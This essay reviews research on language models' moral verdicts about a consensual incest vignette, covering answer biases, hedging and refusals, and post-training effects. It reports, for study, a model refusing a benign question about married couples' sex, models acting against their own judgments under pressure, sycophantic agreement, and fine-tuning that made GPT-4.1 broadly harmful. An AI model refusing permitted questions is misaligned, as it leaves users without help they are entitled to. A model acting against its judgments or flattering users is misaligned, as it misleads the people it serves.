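Rating scales hide hedging in a different way. Oliver and colleagues told models to rate each vignette from 0 to 4 and not to hedge. A 2 means "somewhat wrong", but it is also the midpoint, so a model with no verdict might choose it for that reason. A researcher could distinguish mild disapproval from avoidance by extending the scale to 6 and keeping "somewhat wrong" at 2. A model that meant "somewhat wrong" should still answer 2, while one that was avoiding the question should move to 3, the new midpoint. It would be simpler to offer "no verdict" as a separate answer.

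### "Is it wrong?" and "Is it acceptable?"

A model that answers "no" to "Was it wrong?" should answer "yes" to "Was it acceptable?", but models often fail this test. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. One of its studies used everyday dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and asked about doing something and about not doing it. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the models, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

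*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same preference for "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral options labeled A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model.

A small example shows what this could do to a taboo case. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Was it wrong?" in 40 of 100 attempts, and also answers "yes" to "Was it acceptable?" in 40 of 100. By the first question it condemns the siblings 40 percent of the time, and by the second, 60 percent. Huang and colleagues separate the judgment from the habit with two formulas, where p is the share of condemning answers to the first question and q is the share of condemning answers to the second:

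judgment = (p + q) / 2 = (0.4 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.5

bias = (p − q) / 2 = (0.4 − 0.6) / 2 = −0.1

When the question was plain, every model in the data preferred "no" in all six languages. The bias averaged −0.11 (negative values mean a preference for "no"), a difference of 22 percentage points between opposite wordings. It was larger for acceptable acts than for violations, with disputed acts in between.

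Asking a model both whether it approves of an act and whether it opposes it, then averaging the answers, removes much of the yes/no bias but can hide some of it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) used 20 dilemmas and ten models to separate a preference for the word "no" from a preference for the option printed last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall bias, 0.91 out of a possible 1, of which 0.70 came from the word and 0.21 from the position. A model can also look consistent because two opposing biases cancel out. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed almost no bias in yes/no questions, but when neutral labels replaced "yes" and "no", it leaned by 0.42 toward the verdict that affirmed the question, that is, toward approving when asked about approval and toward opposing when asked about opposition.

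Some answers that look inconsistent are reasonable. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) described a man who needs money for his daughter's surgery and had 16 models agree or disagree with proposals such as "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store". They counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the robbery, and by that count the American commercial models' support rose from 40 to 98 percent. But a person who thinks an act is allowed and not required should reject both statements.

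Elkins and Chun acknowledge this but say it hardly ever happened, since human readers found only one case among 198 replies. Their dilemmas, though, ask what somebody ought to do in a crisis. For a private act between willing adults, the obvious permissive answer is "allowed but not required", so a model can consistently deny both that Julie and Mark should have done it and that they should not have. Asking whether the act was "right" or "wrong" causes a similar problem, because an act can be neither. Asking whether it was "wrong" or "acceptable" leaves much less room for an answer in between.

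The six models in the three AI Roundtable debates about incest voted only on whether it was wrong or immoral, not on whether it was acceptable, so their votes may include some of this bias.

### Counting replies without a verdict

Suppose a researcher tells two imaginary models the story of Julie and Mark 100 times each and sorts the replies.

| Reply | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 18 | 60 |
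| Not wrong | 12 | 40 |
| Not wrong if the facts are as stated | 10 | 0 |
| Surveys views | 40 | 0 |
| Refuses | 20 | 0 |

If the researcher keeps only the plain verdicts, both models condemn the act 60 percent of the time, with 18 / (18 + 12) for Model D and 60 / (60 + 40) for Model E. But someone who asks Model E is more than three times as likely to be told that the siblings did wrong as someone who asks Model D.

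The ten conditional verdicts belong with "not wrong", since the story meets their condition. Counting them there lowers the share of Model D's verdicts that condemn the act to 18 / (18 + 22) = 45 percent, so most of its verdicts favor the siblings. We don't know what verdicts Model D would have given in the other 60 replies. Its condemnation rate across all replies could be anywhere from 18 percent, if it would have condemned the act in none of those 60, to 78 percent, if it would have done so in all of them. A fair report would give all the counts and this range.

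Dropping the unknown replies would be safe only if the model withheld judgment at random, and it may not. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer a survey on attitudes to abortion in the role of 627 different people. Llama 3.1 8B refused for 8 to 10 percent of them in each run, and no other model refused at all. Over three runs, Llama refused at least once for 75 percent of the people whose race was listed as "Other", but for only 8 percent of the White people. Leaving out the refusals would have made the "Other" group underrepresented in the results.

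Another solution is to insist on an answer. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, when ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet replied that an AI has no moral preferences, the researchers sent a follow-up asking it to choose one of the options. This fills the gap in the data, but an ordinary user would have seen the first reply, so a study should report both.

Sorting free replies also takes care. Elkins and Chun found that GPT-4o mini matched human readers well on support and opposition but never used the categories for uncertainty and refusal. The newer GPT-5 mini labeled every reply as support or opposition. Huang had more success with a narrower task, in which models stated a decision in their own words and a second model recorded their choice, with "no clear commitment" as an option. Two families of models agreed on 99.3 percent of the replies that both scored. This doesn't prove that either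 is right about hedges, so a person should still read a sample of hedged replies.

### Refusals on lawful adult topics

Few studies directly measure how models respond to lawful sexual topics, and most of those tested older models. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) asked models how far they agreed with everyday moral rules, and found that refusals clustered around sexual conduct and mental health. Llama 3.1 405B would not rate the statement that it is normal for married couples to have sexual relations. It said it could not help with sexual activity between adults and minors, though the statement does not mention minors. The model apparently reacted to the subject rather than to the statement. Such a reply to Julie and Mark's story would not show whether the model objects to the act on grounds of purity.

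*Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (2025) gave four models sexual requests of increasing explicitness, including role-play, so it tested what they would write rather than how they would judge an act. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* found that models failed to comply with 92 percent of requests in its category of sex-related crimes, but a request for help with a crime is very different from a question about two consenting adults.

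No published study seems to report how often the models of late 2026 refuse or moralize when someone asks about a private act between adults. The closest figure for recent models comes from Huang and colleagues, who found a clear side in 85 percent of free replies. That figure covers every kind of story they used, from innocent oddities to cruelty, and does not separate refusals from hedges.

### Which reply is right

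Counting a model's replies, however accurately, doesn't settle which of them it should give. One view is that it should follow the harm-and-consent principle and tell the user that Julie and Mark did nothing wrong if the facts are as stated. Such a model condemns people only if it can name someone they harmed or whose valid consent they lacked. Users can also check each condition for themselves. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities argue in a *Nature* paper, quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that public trust depends on "showing how and why a model responds to a moral scenario". A short list of conditions makes that easier.

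But the principle is itself one side of the argument. A model that follows it in effect tells everyone who condemns the siblings that purity and family duty count for nothing. A defender can reply that people who disagree about religion and the good life have to give up less under this principle than under any other. That is a strong reason to use it as a limit on the law, but it doesn't settle whether the siblings did wrong.

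A second view is that a model should share the public's moral reactions. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) imply this in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, which tested eight models on reproductive ethics. When asked about an infertile couple who want the wife's brother to be their sperm donor, one of the best-performing models approved of the plan and encouraged them. Xu and colleagues treat this as more than a factual mistake, because conception between such close relatives is "intuitively unacceptable within nearly all human moral frameworks". In their view, a person would have recoiled, and the model's failure to object shows that it lacks something basic.

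The model's answer was bad, but the case doesn't show that a model needs a taboo to answer well. If the wife's own egg is used, the child's genetic parents would be full siblings, which greatly raises the risk of inherited disease. The harm-and-consent principle is enough to justify an objection, because the child is a third party. That objection doesn't apply to the siblings Julie and Mark, because they used contraception, so a model could consistently warn the couple and excuse Julie and Mark.

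*Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes a contrasting case from the *Nature* paper, in which a father donates sperm so that his son can have a child. This resembles incest, but the father and his son's partner are not blood relatives. A model that had only learned the public's disgust might condemn both donations, while a model that understood the danger of inbreeding would distinguish them.

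Matching public opinion also requires choosing whose opinion to match, and an average of the Philadelphia students' views and their poorer neighbors' would represent neither group. Xu and colleagues scored their models against Chinese regulations, which makes sense for a clinic in China but can't settle what is wrong everywhere. Even so, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) found in *Beyond Verdicts* that 52 of 69 papers on models' moral competence compared the models' answers with some reference standard, often ordinary people's judgments. Only ten checked whether a verdict was reasonable regardless of whether it matched a standard.

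Snoswell and colleagues argue that many moral questions have no single correct answer that all reasonable people would accept. This can support a third view, which is that models should stay neutral on such questions and describe the arguments instead. A company's chatbot talks to people of every religion and none, and it may be wrong for one product to push them all toward the same opinion. Snoswell and colleagues do not go this far. They want evaluators to judge whether models reason well and consistently, and two models could meet that standard while giving opposite verdicts on Julie and Mark.

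Neutrality requires a moral judgment, because somebody has to decide which disagreements are reasonable. Most models would not answer a question about interracial marriage by surveying both sides, though many Americans once condemned it as unnatural. Surveying opinion about Julie and Mark but not about interracial marriage therefore treats the case against the siblings as worth considering. A list of other people's opinions is also little help to someone who feels ashamed of a harmless act and wants to know whether they did wrong.

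A fourth view is that this history gives models a reason to question taboos. In the United States in 1850, even saying that there was nothing wrong with interracial relationships would have broken a taboo, yet the people who said so were right. The philosopher Evan Williams argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) that today's societies are probably also committing serious wrongs without noticing. If so, training a model to avoid whatever offends people now could stop it from helping them find their mistakes.

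But the famous examples are taboos that deserved to be abandoned. Other taboos, such as the one against torture, protect people, and a clever argument for relaxing them should make a listener more suspicious. A model can also identify a taboo, or argue against one, without being able to tell which taboos are mistaken. A model that tends to agree with its users may question a prohibition mainly because the user seems to want it to. This objection is weaker against a model that examines the arguments on both sides and sometimes concludes that the taboo is sound.

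A conditional verdict on the story as written can give defenders of each view much of what they want. A model could say that Julie and Mark did nothing wrong if both freely agreed and nobody was hurt, add that many people would still condemn them for reasons of purity or family duty, and explain those reasons fairly. This still takes a side, so it won't satisfy a strict defender of neutrality, but readers who disagree can see which premise to reject.

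When a real person writes about sleeping with a sibling, the model can't take the details as given, as it can in a hypothetical case. It can't know whether both agreed freely or whether one has power over the other, so it may need to ask before it judges. Researchers have hardly studied whether models can tell when they need more information. Only three of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed tested this.

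## What the verdicts show about post-training

If models condemn purity violations less than people do, post-training is the obvious possible cause. Companies train assistants to be helpful and harmless, and a model rewarded for avoiding harm might learn to judge acts mainly by whether they cause harm. *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025) compared models with 52 people, found that the models scored higher on fairness and liberty, and took this as support for a similar explanation based on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training that rewards the replies people prefer. But comparing models with people could not show what the models were like before that training.

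Set out in steps, the inference runs:

1. Assistants give purity less weight than people do.
2. The base models they come from do not.
3. The difference between base model and assistant isn't an effect of how researchers prompted them.
4. Therefore post-training makes models emphasize care and fairness over purity.

### How well the evidence supports each step

Surveys give fair support to the claim that assistants put less weight on purity. Kirgis found that most models were more lenient than Americans about purity violations, though Mistral and DeepSeek came close to the human average in the ratings that Oliver and colleagues collected. The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses a 2021 survey of 1,282 Norwegians, who averaged 26.7 for care and 20.0 for purity on a scale from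 6 to 36, so a model that puts purity well below care may just resemble Norwegians.

Nobody seems to have published base models' verdicts on private, consensual taboo acts. The closest study, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), placed base and post-trained versions of three models on political ideology scales built from US election surveys. On the 2024 scale, all three base models were near the political center, and their post-trained versions were 1.6 to 3.0 points further left, close to the position of strong Democrats.

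A shift in models' stated politics is poor evidence that post-training makes them more lenient about purity, because politics only weakly predicts how harshly Americans judge purity violations and hardly predicts their views on incest. Such a shift may also be superficial. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, argues that post-training leaves the model's underlying partisan structure intact.

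It is hard to rule out prompting as the cause of differences between base models and assistants, because researchers usually question them differently. An assistant receives a question in a chat format, while a base model continues a text that may suggest a particular speaker. Assistants' answers also change with the persona they are given. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), one persona raised models' scores for authority and purity, while another lowered their scores on all the moral foundations. Base models may also fail to answer the question. The study of political ideology had to exclude Mistral Nemo because its base version chose answers by their position in the list.

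Even a real difference between base and post-trained models under identical prompts would not show that post-training emphasizes care and fairness. Suppose a base model rates violations of care and purity at 3.0 each, on a scale from 0 to 4. Post-training could create a gap of 0.6 by raising the care rating to 3.6 or by lowering the purity rating to 2.4. Only the first change would add emphasis to care, and a study that reports only the foundations' relative weights can't distinguish the two.

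### Moral directions inside models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* directly compares base models with their post-trained versions, though it examines their internal workings more than their verdicts. It covers seven base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, along with the post-trained version of each.

As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers, or successive stages of processing, produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers looked for a pattern in these numbers that goes with each of five moral foundations. Starting from the vignettes by Clifford and colleagues, they had GPT-5 mini write more in the same style and had people check them. This gave them over 200 scenarios for each foundation and as many breaches of mere social convention. For each layer, they calculated a direction v:

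v = (average activations for purity − average activations for comparison scenarios) / length of that difference

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 4) for purity and (2, 0) for social convention. The difference is (3, 4) and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing the difference by its length gives v = (0.6, 0.8). To score a new text with activations (1, 2), the researchers multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A higher score means the text resembles the purity scenarios more.

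The researchers then scored Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. In all seven base models, each foundation's direction separated posts labeled with that foundation from comparison posts, by 0.16 to 0.71 times the typical spread within a group. The largest separation was for purity, in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers conclude that moral structure arises in pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, and that post-training selectively alters it.

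The separations are modest. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the base model with the clearest separation averaged 0.66 across the foundations. Each result also comes from the layer where the separation was largest, which tends to exaggerate it. Purity scenarios often mention sex, corpses or food, so a purity direction could be tracking those subjects rather than moral concern.

A second study reduces this worry. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for topic and structure. It found distinct directions for six foundations in base OLMo models, which the research institute Ai2 publishes with copies saved during training. The relations between these directions took shape early in pretraining. The two studies' results for purity differ, however. Purity stood apart from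 the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, while Reblitz-Richardson most consistently found it paired with care.

Post-training affected purity differently across models. It increased the separation for purity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B but reduced the separation for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama 3.1 8B it increased the separation for care by 0.35, while in the 70B version the separation changed by no more than 0.14 for any foundation. The increase in Mistral is evidence against the idea that post-training generally blurs the concept of purity.

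The study also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many narrower patterns called features. The features best matched the directions for fairness and loyalty in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and those for care and purity in the post-trained version. This suggests that purity became more prominent, but the two versions had different autoencoders, trained on different text, which may explain some of the change.

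The model's "purity" features also cover a broad range of topics, some with little connection to the Julie and Mark case. One in the base version responded to text about Christian moral education for children, and one in the post-trained version responded to text about health and immunity.

### Steering a model toward purity

To test whether these directions affect what models say, the researchers added them to the activations while a model answered a questionnaire about moral values:

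new activations = old activations + α × v

A positive α pushes the model toward the foundation and a negative α pushes it away. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation changed almost in proportion to α. The largest pushes were 20 percent of the activations' typical size. In the 11 models also tested on general knowledge, the pushes lowered test scores by at most 2.25 percentage points, so a general breakdown of the models does not explain the changes.

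In the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, purity responded to steering more than four times as strongly as authority, but less strongly than care. Post-training again affected model families differently, making the Qwen models two to four times less responsive to steering and Llama 3.1 8B more than three times as responsive.

Steering provides causal evidence, unlike the separation of Reddit posts. But the questionnaire measures how well general statements describe the respondent, so its scores may not predict a verdict on a particular act. The main results also report each direction's effect on its own foundation. Steering that made a model agree with every statement would raise the purity score too, so showing an effect specific to purity would require the other scores to move less.

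### Why a change in geometry is not a change in verdicts

A clearer purity direction means that a model's activations distinguish texts about purity better. It doesn't mean that the model objects more strongly to impurity, just as someone who learns to tell wines apart need not enjoy wine more. A simplified equation separates the two:

added condemnation = strength of the purity signal × weight given to it

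Suppose a base model has a purity signal of 0.5 and a weight of 2, so purity adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 point to its rating of an act. If post-training raises the signal to 0.75 but lowers the weight to 1, purity adds 0.75 points. The model recognizes purity better but condemns impurity less. The changes in Mistral and Qwen are in the signal, and we can't infer the weight from them.

Similarly, the steering results show that pushing a model along the purity direction can change its answers, but not that post-training pushed it that way. Researchers could have the base and post-trained versions rate the same taboo act, then steer both toward purity and see how far each rating moves.

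### Studies that vary post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example replies, followed by preference training on comparisons between better and worse replies. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked four base models through these stages using 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Another model judged whether each reply supported the issue, opposed it or stayed neutral.

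The example replies used in training had the largest effect on the models' stances. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the neutral share of its stances on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, another common dataset, barely changed the neutral share and raised support by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat produced neutrality because its replies came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A model that describes the range of opinion about Julie and Mark may therefore have learned to do this from an older chatbot's replies, without any developer deciding that the case was morally open.

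Standard preference training usually changed stances less. On abortion, none of three methods moved any stance by more than 13 points. The preferred and rejected replies in the dataset expressed similar values, so training on them did little to favor one stance over another. Preference training did shift the model's stances when it used a dataset built so that the replies expressed different values.

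Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the mathematics behind such shifts. In the ideal case, preference training gives each answer a new probability proportional to

base probability × exp(β × reward)

where β is larger when training lets the model move further from the base model. Suppose a base model says "wrong" 60 percent of the time and "not wrong" 40 percent, "not wrong" earns 0.2 more reward, and β is 10. The weight of "not wrong" becomes 0.4 × exp(2) ≈ 2.96, against 0.6 for "wrong", so the model now says "not wrong" 2.96 / 3.56 ≈ 83 percent of the time. A slight preference among raters can thus reverse a verdict. If the two answers earned equal reward, the base model's 60 to 40 split would remain.

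Training on other subjects can also change a verdict. Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions to train three models to favor one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models soon took that side on nearly every new question, even when they had first leaned the other way. They also did so on questions about work and family, which the training had left out. A model that learns to favor personal choice in ordinary matters might therefore excuse Julie and Mark even if no rater saw a taboo case. The models also became worse at arguing for the opposing view on request, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. The experiment did not cover purity, and its one-sided training is much simpler than the training companies do.

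The best way to control for pretraining is to compare versions of one base model that were post-trained differently. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares two such versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta's version took actions it had judged wrong more often under pressure than without it. Ai2's version, Tulu 3, showed no such gap. In Ai2's own model, OLMo 3, the gap was present after supervised fine-tuning, and later stages changed it little. The study measures whether models act on their verdicts, not which verdicts they reach, but it shows that different kinds of post-training can have different effects.

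*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) also found differences between post-trained OLMo models, two tuned to follow instructions and two tuned to reason at length. The researchers asked the models about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Depending on the model, 58 to 99 percent of answers called reporting the crime right, and 11 to 78 percent predicted that people would report it. The comparison included no base model, so it can't show what post-training added. It also provides no evidence about purity, because words associated with Sanctity were so rare in the models' explanations that the researchers left them out.

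Even training with no moral content can change a model's moral answers. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1, all already post-trained, on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. This made the models broadly harmful. Fine-tuning them next on the correct answers partly reversed the damage.

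The researchers scored each moral foundation from −0.5, the original model's usual side, to 0.5, the opposite side. The average questionnaire score across foundations rose from −0.17 to 0.09 after fine-tuning on the wrong answers, then fell to −0.30 after fine-tuning on the correct ones. When the models chose between purity and degradation to describe themselves, their answers reversed in the same way, but their answers to the questionnaire's purity items did not. Vaugrante and colleagues attribute such mismatches to ambiguous items. Whatever the cause, the same fine-tuning seemed to reverse a model's attitude to purity on one measure but not the other, so a study of post-training that uses a single measure could easily mislead.

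### What developers' written rules predict

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. If a legal activity endangers only the person who wants help with it, Claude should generally lean toward that person's autonomy. The constitution lists unrequested moralizing and refusing to engage with hypotheticals among the failures of an overcautious assistant. When informed people disagree because their values differ, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer an opinion. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised several times since 2024, similarly asks for an objective account of the main views on contested questions and discourages preaching.

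These rules mostly concern how a model treats its users, not whether Julie and Mark did wrong. If they influenced the verdict at all, they would probably lead to a balanced survey of views or a permissive answer based on autonomy. Yet in the AI Roundtable debate that stipulated consent and protection, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were the only models that voted "wrong". The required vote ruled out a balanced survey, but both models could have chosen the permissive answer.

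Kirgis had predicted more specifically that Anthropic's use of a written constitution might make its models respond more strongly to fairness and loyalty than OpenAI's. OpenAI's models were especially lenient about loyalty. But the two companies differ in far more than their written rules, so this is weak evidence that the rules caused the difference.

### Other explanations

Models may have learned their leniency about purity from secular, Western text before post-training. The Norwegian survey shows that a secular, Western population can score much lower on purity than on care, and *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites research suggesting that English-centered training text skews models toward Western values. However, the web also contains sermons, religious schoolbooks and a great deal of outrage, as the feature for Christian moral education illustrates. A base model's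 leniency therefore depends on which of these kinds of text it imitates when it judges an act.

Pretraining can also shape the verdict through post-training. During preference training, developers often score replies with a reward model, which is usually built from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues that reward models carry over values from their own pretraining. Leniency that first appears during preference training could therefore come from the text the reward model was pretrained on.

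A narrower explanation is that the models' leniency comes from the literature on dumbfounding. Models mention Haidt unprompted when they discuss incest, so they may have learned how philosophers and psychologists usually handle the example. If so, they should be most lenient about Julie and Mark and less lenient about a new story with the same structure. Post-training could still contribute, perhaps just by making a model more likely to give the academic answer than to condemn the act in anger.

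Kirgis found that models from the same company tended to cluster, and that one of the two main differences between models was a trade-off between purity on one side and fairness and liberty on the other. Differences between companies could come from post-training or from pretraining, since each company chooses its own methods and text, and Kirgis says the study can't identify the source. Post-training also had opposite effects on purity in Mistral and Qwen, so a single explanation is unlikely to fit every developer.

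### The comparison that would settle it

Testing this inference requires giving the same consensual vignettes to every checkpoint, or saved copy, of an open model, from early pretraining to the finished assistant. OLMo is a good candidate because Ai2 publishes checkpoints from pretraining and post-training. Each vignette should have two versions that differ only in whether the people are siblings or strangers, so that researchers can calculate d, the extra condemnation due to the taboo, at each checkpoint. The test should also include harmful acts that break no taboo. If d falls during post-training while ratings of the harmful acts stay the same, post-training has weakened the objection to breaking the taboo without increasing the emphasis on care.

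Each explanation predicts a different result, so the researchers should compare the probabilities of "wrong" and "acceptable" as the next word after each story at every checkpoint. They should present the stories as plain text, because base models can't reliably follow instructions, and average over both orders of the two words. They should then repeat the test in chat format on the later checkpoints.

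| Explanation | d in the base model | d after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training weakens purity | High | Low in both plain text and chat format |
| Secular text in pretraining | Low | Low |
| Familiarity with the dumbfounding literature | Low for Julie and Mark, higher for new stories | The same pattern |
| Prompting | High | High in plain text, low in chat format |

A drop in d after supervised fine-tuning could still come from learning the assistant's format rather than its values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a way to separate the two effects. The researchers took 50,000 examples from the data used to train Tulu 3, had a model remove every example relevant to any of 66 listed values, and fine-tuned base models on 19,748 of the rest. These models learn to answer questions from examples with little moral content. If their d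 stays high while the ordinary assistant's d falls, the removed examples are the likely cause of the fall. Running the same vignettes on Meta's and Ai2's versions of Llama 3.1 would then show whether d falls under both companies' training or only one's.
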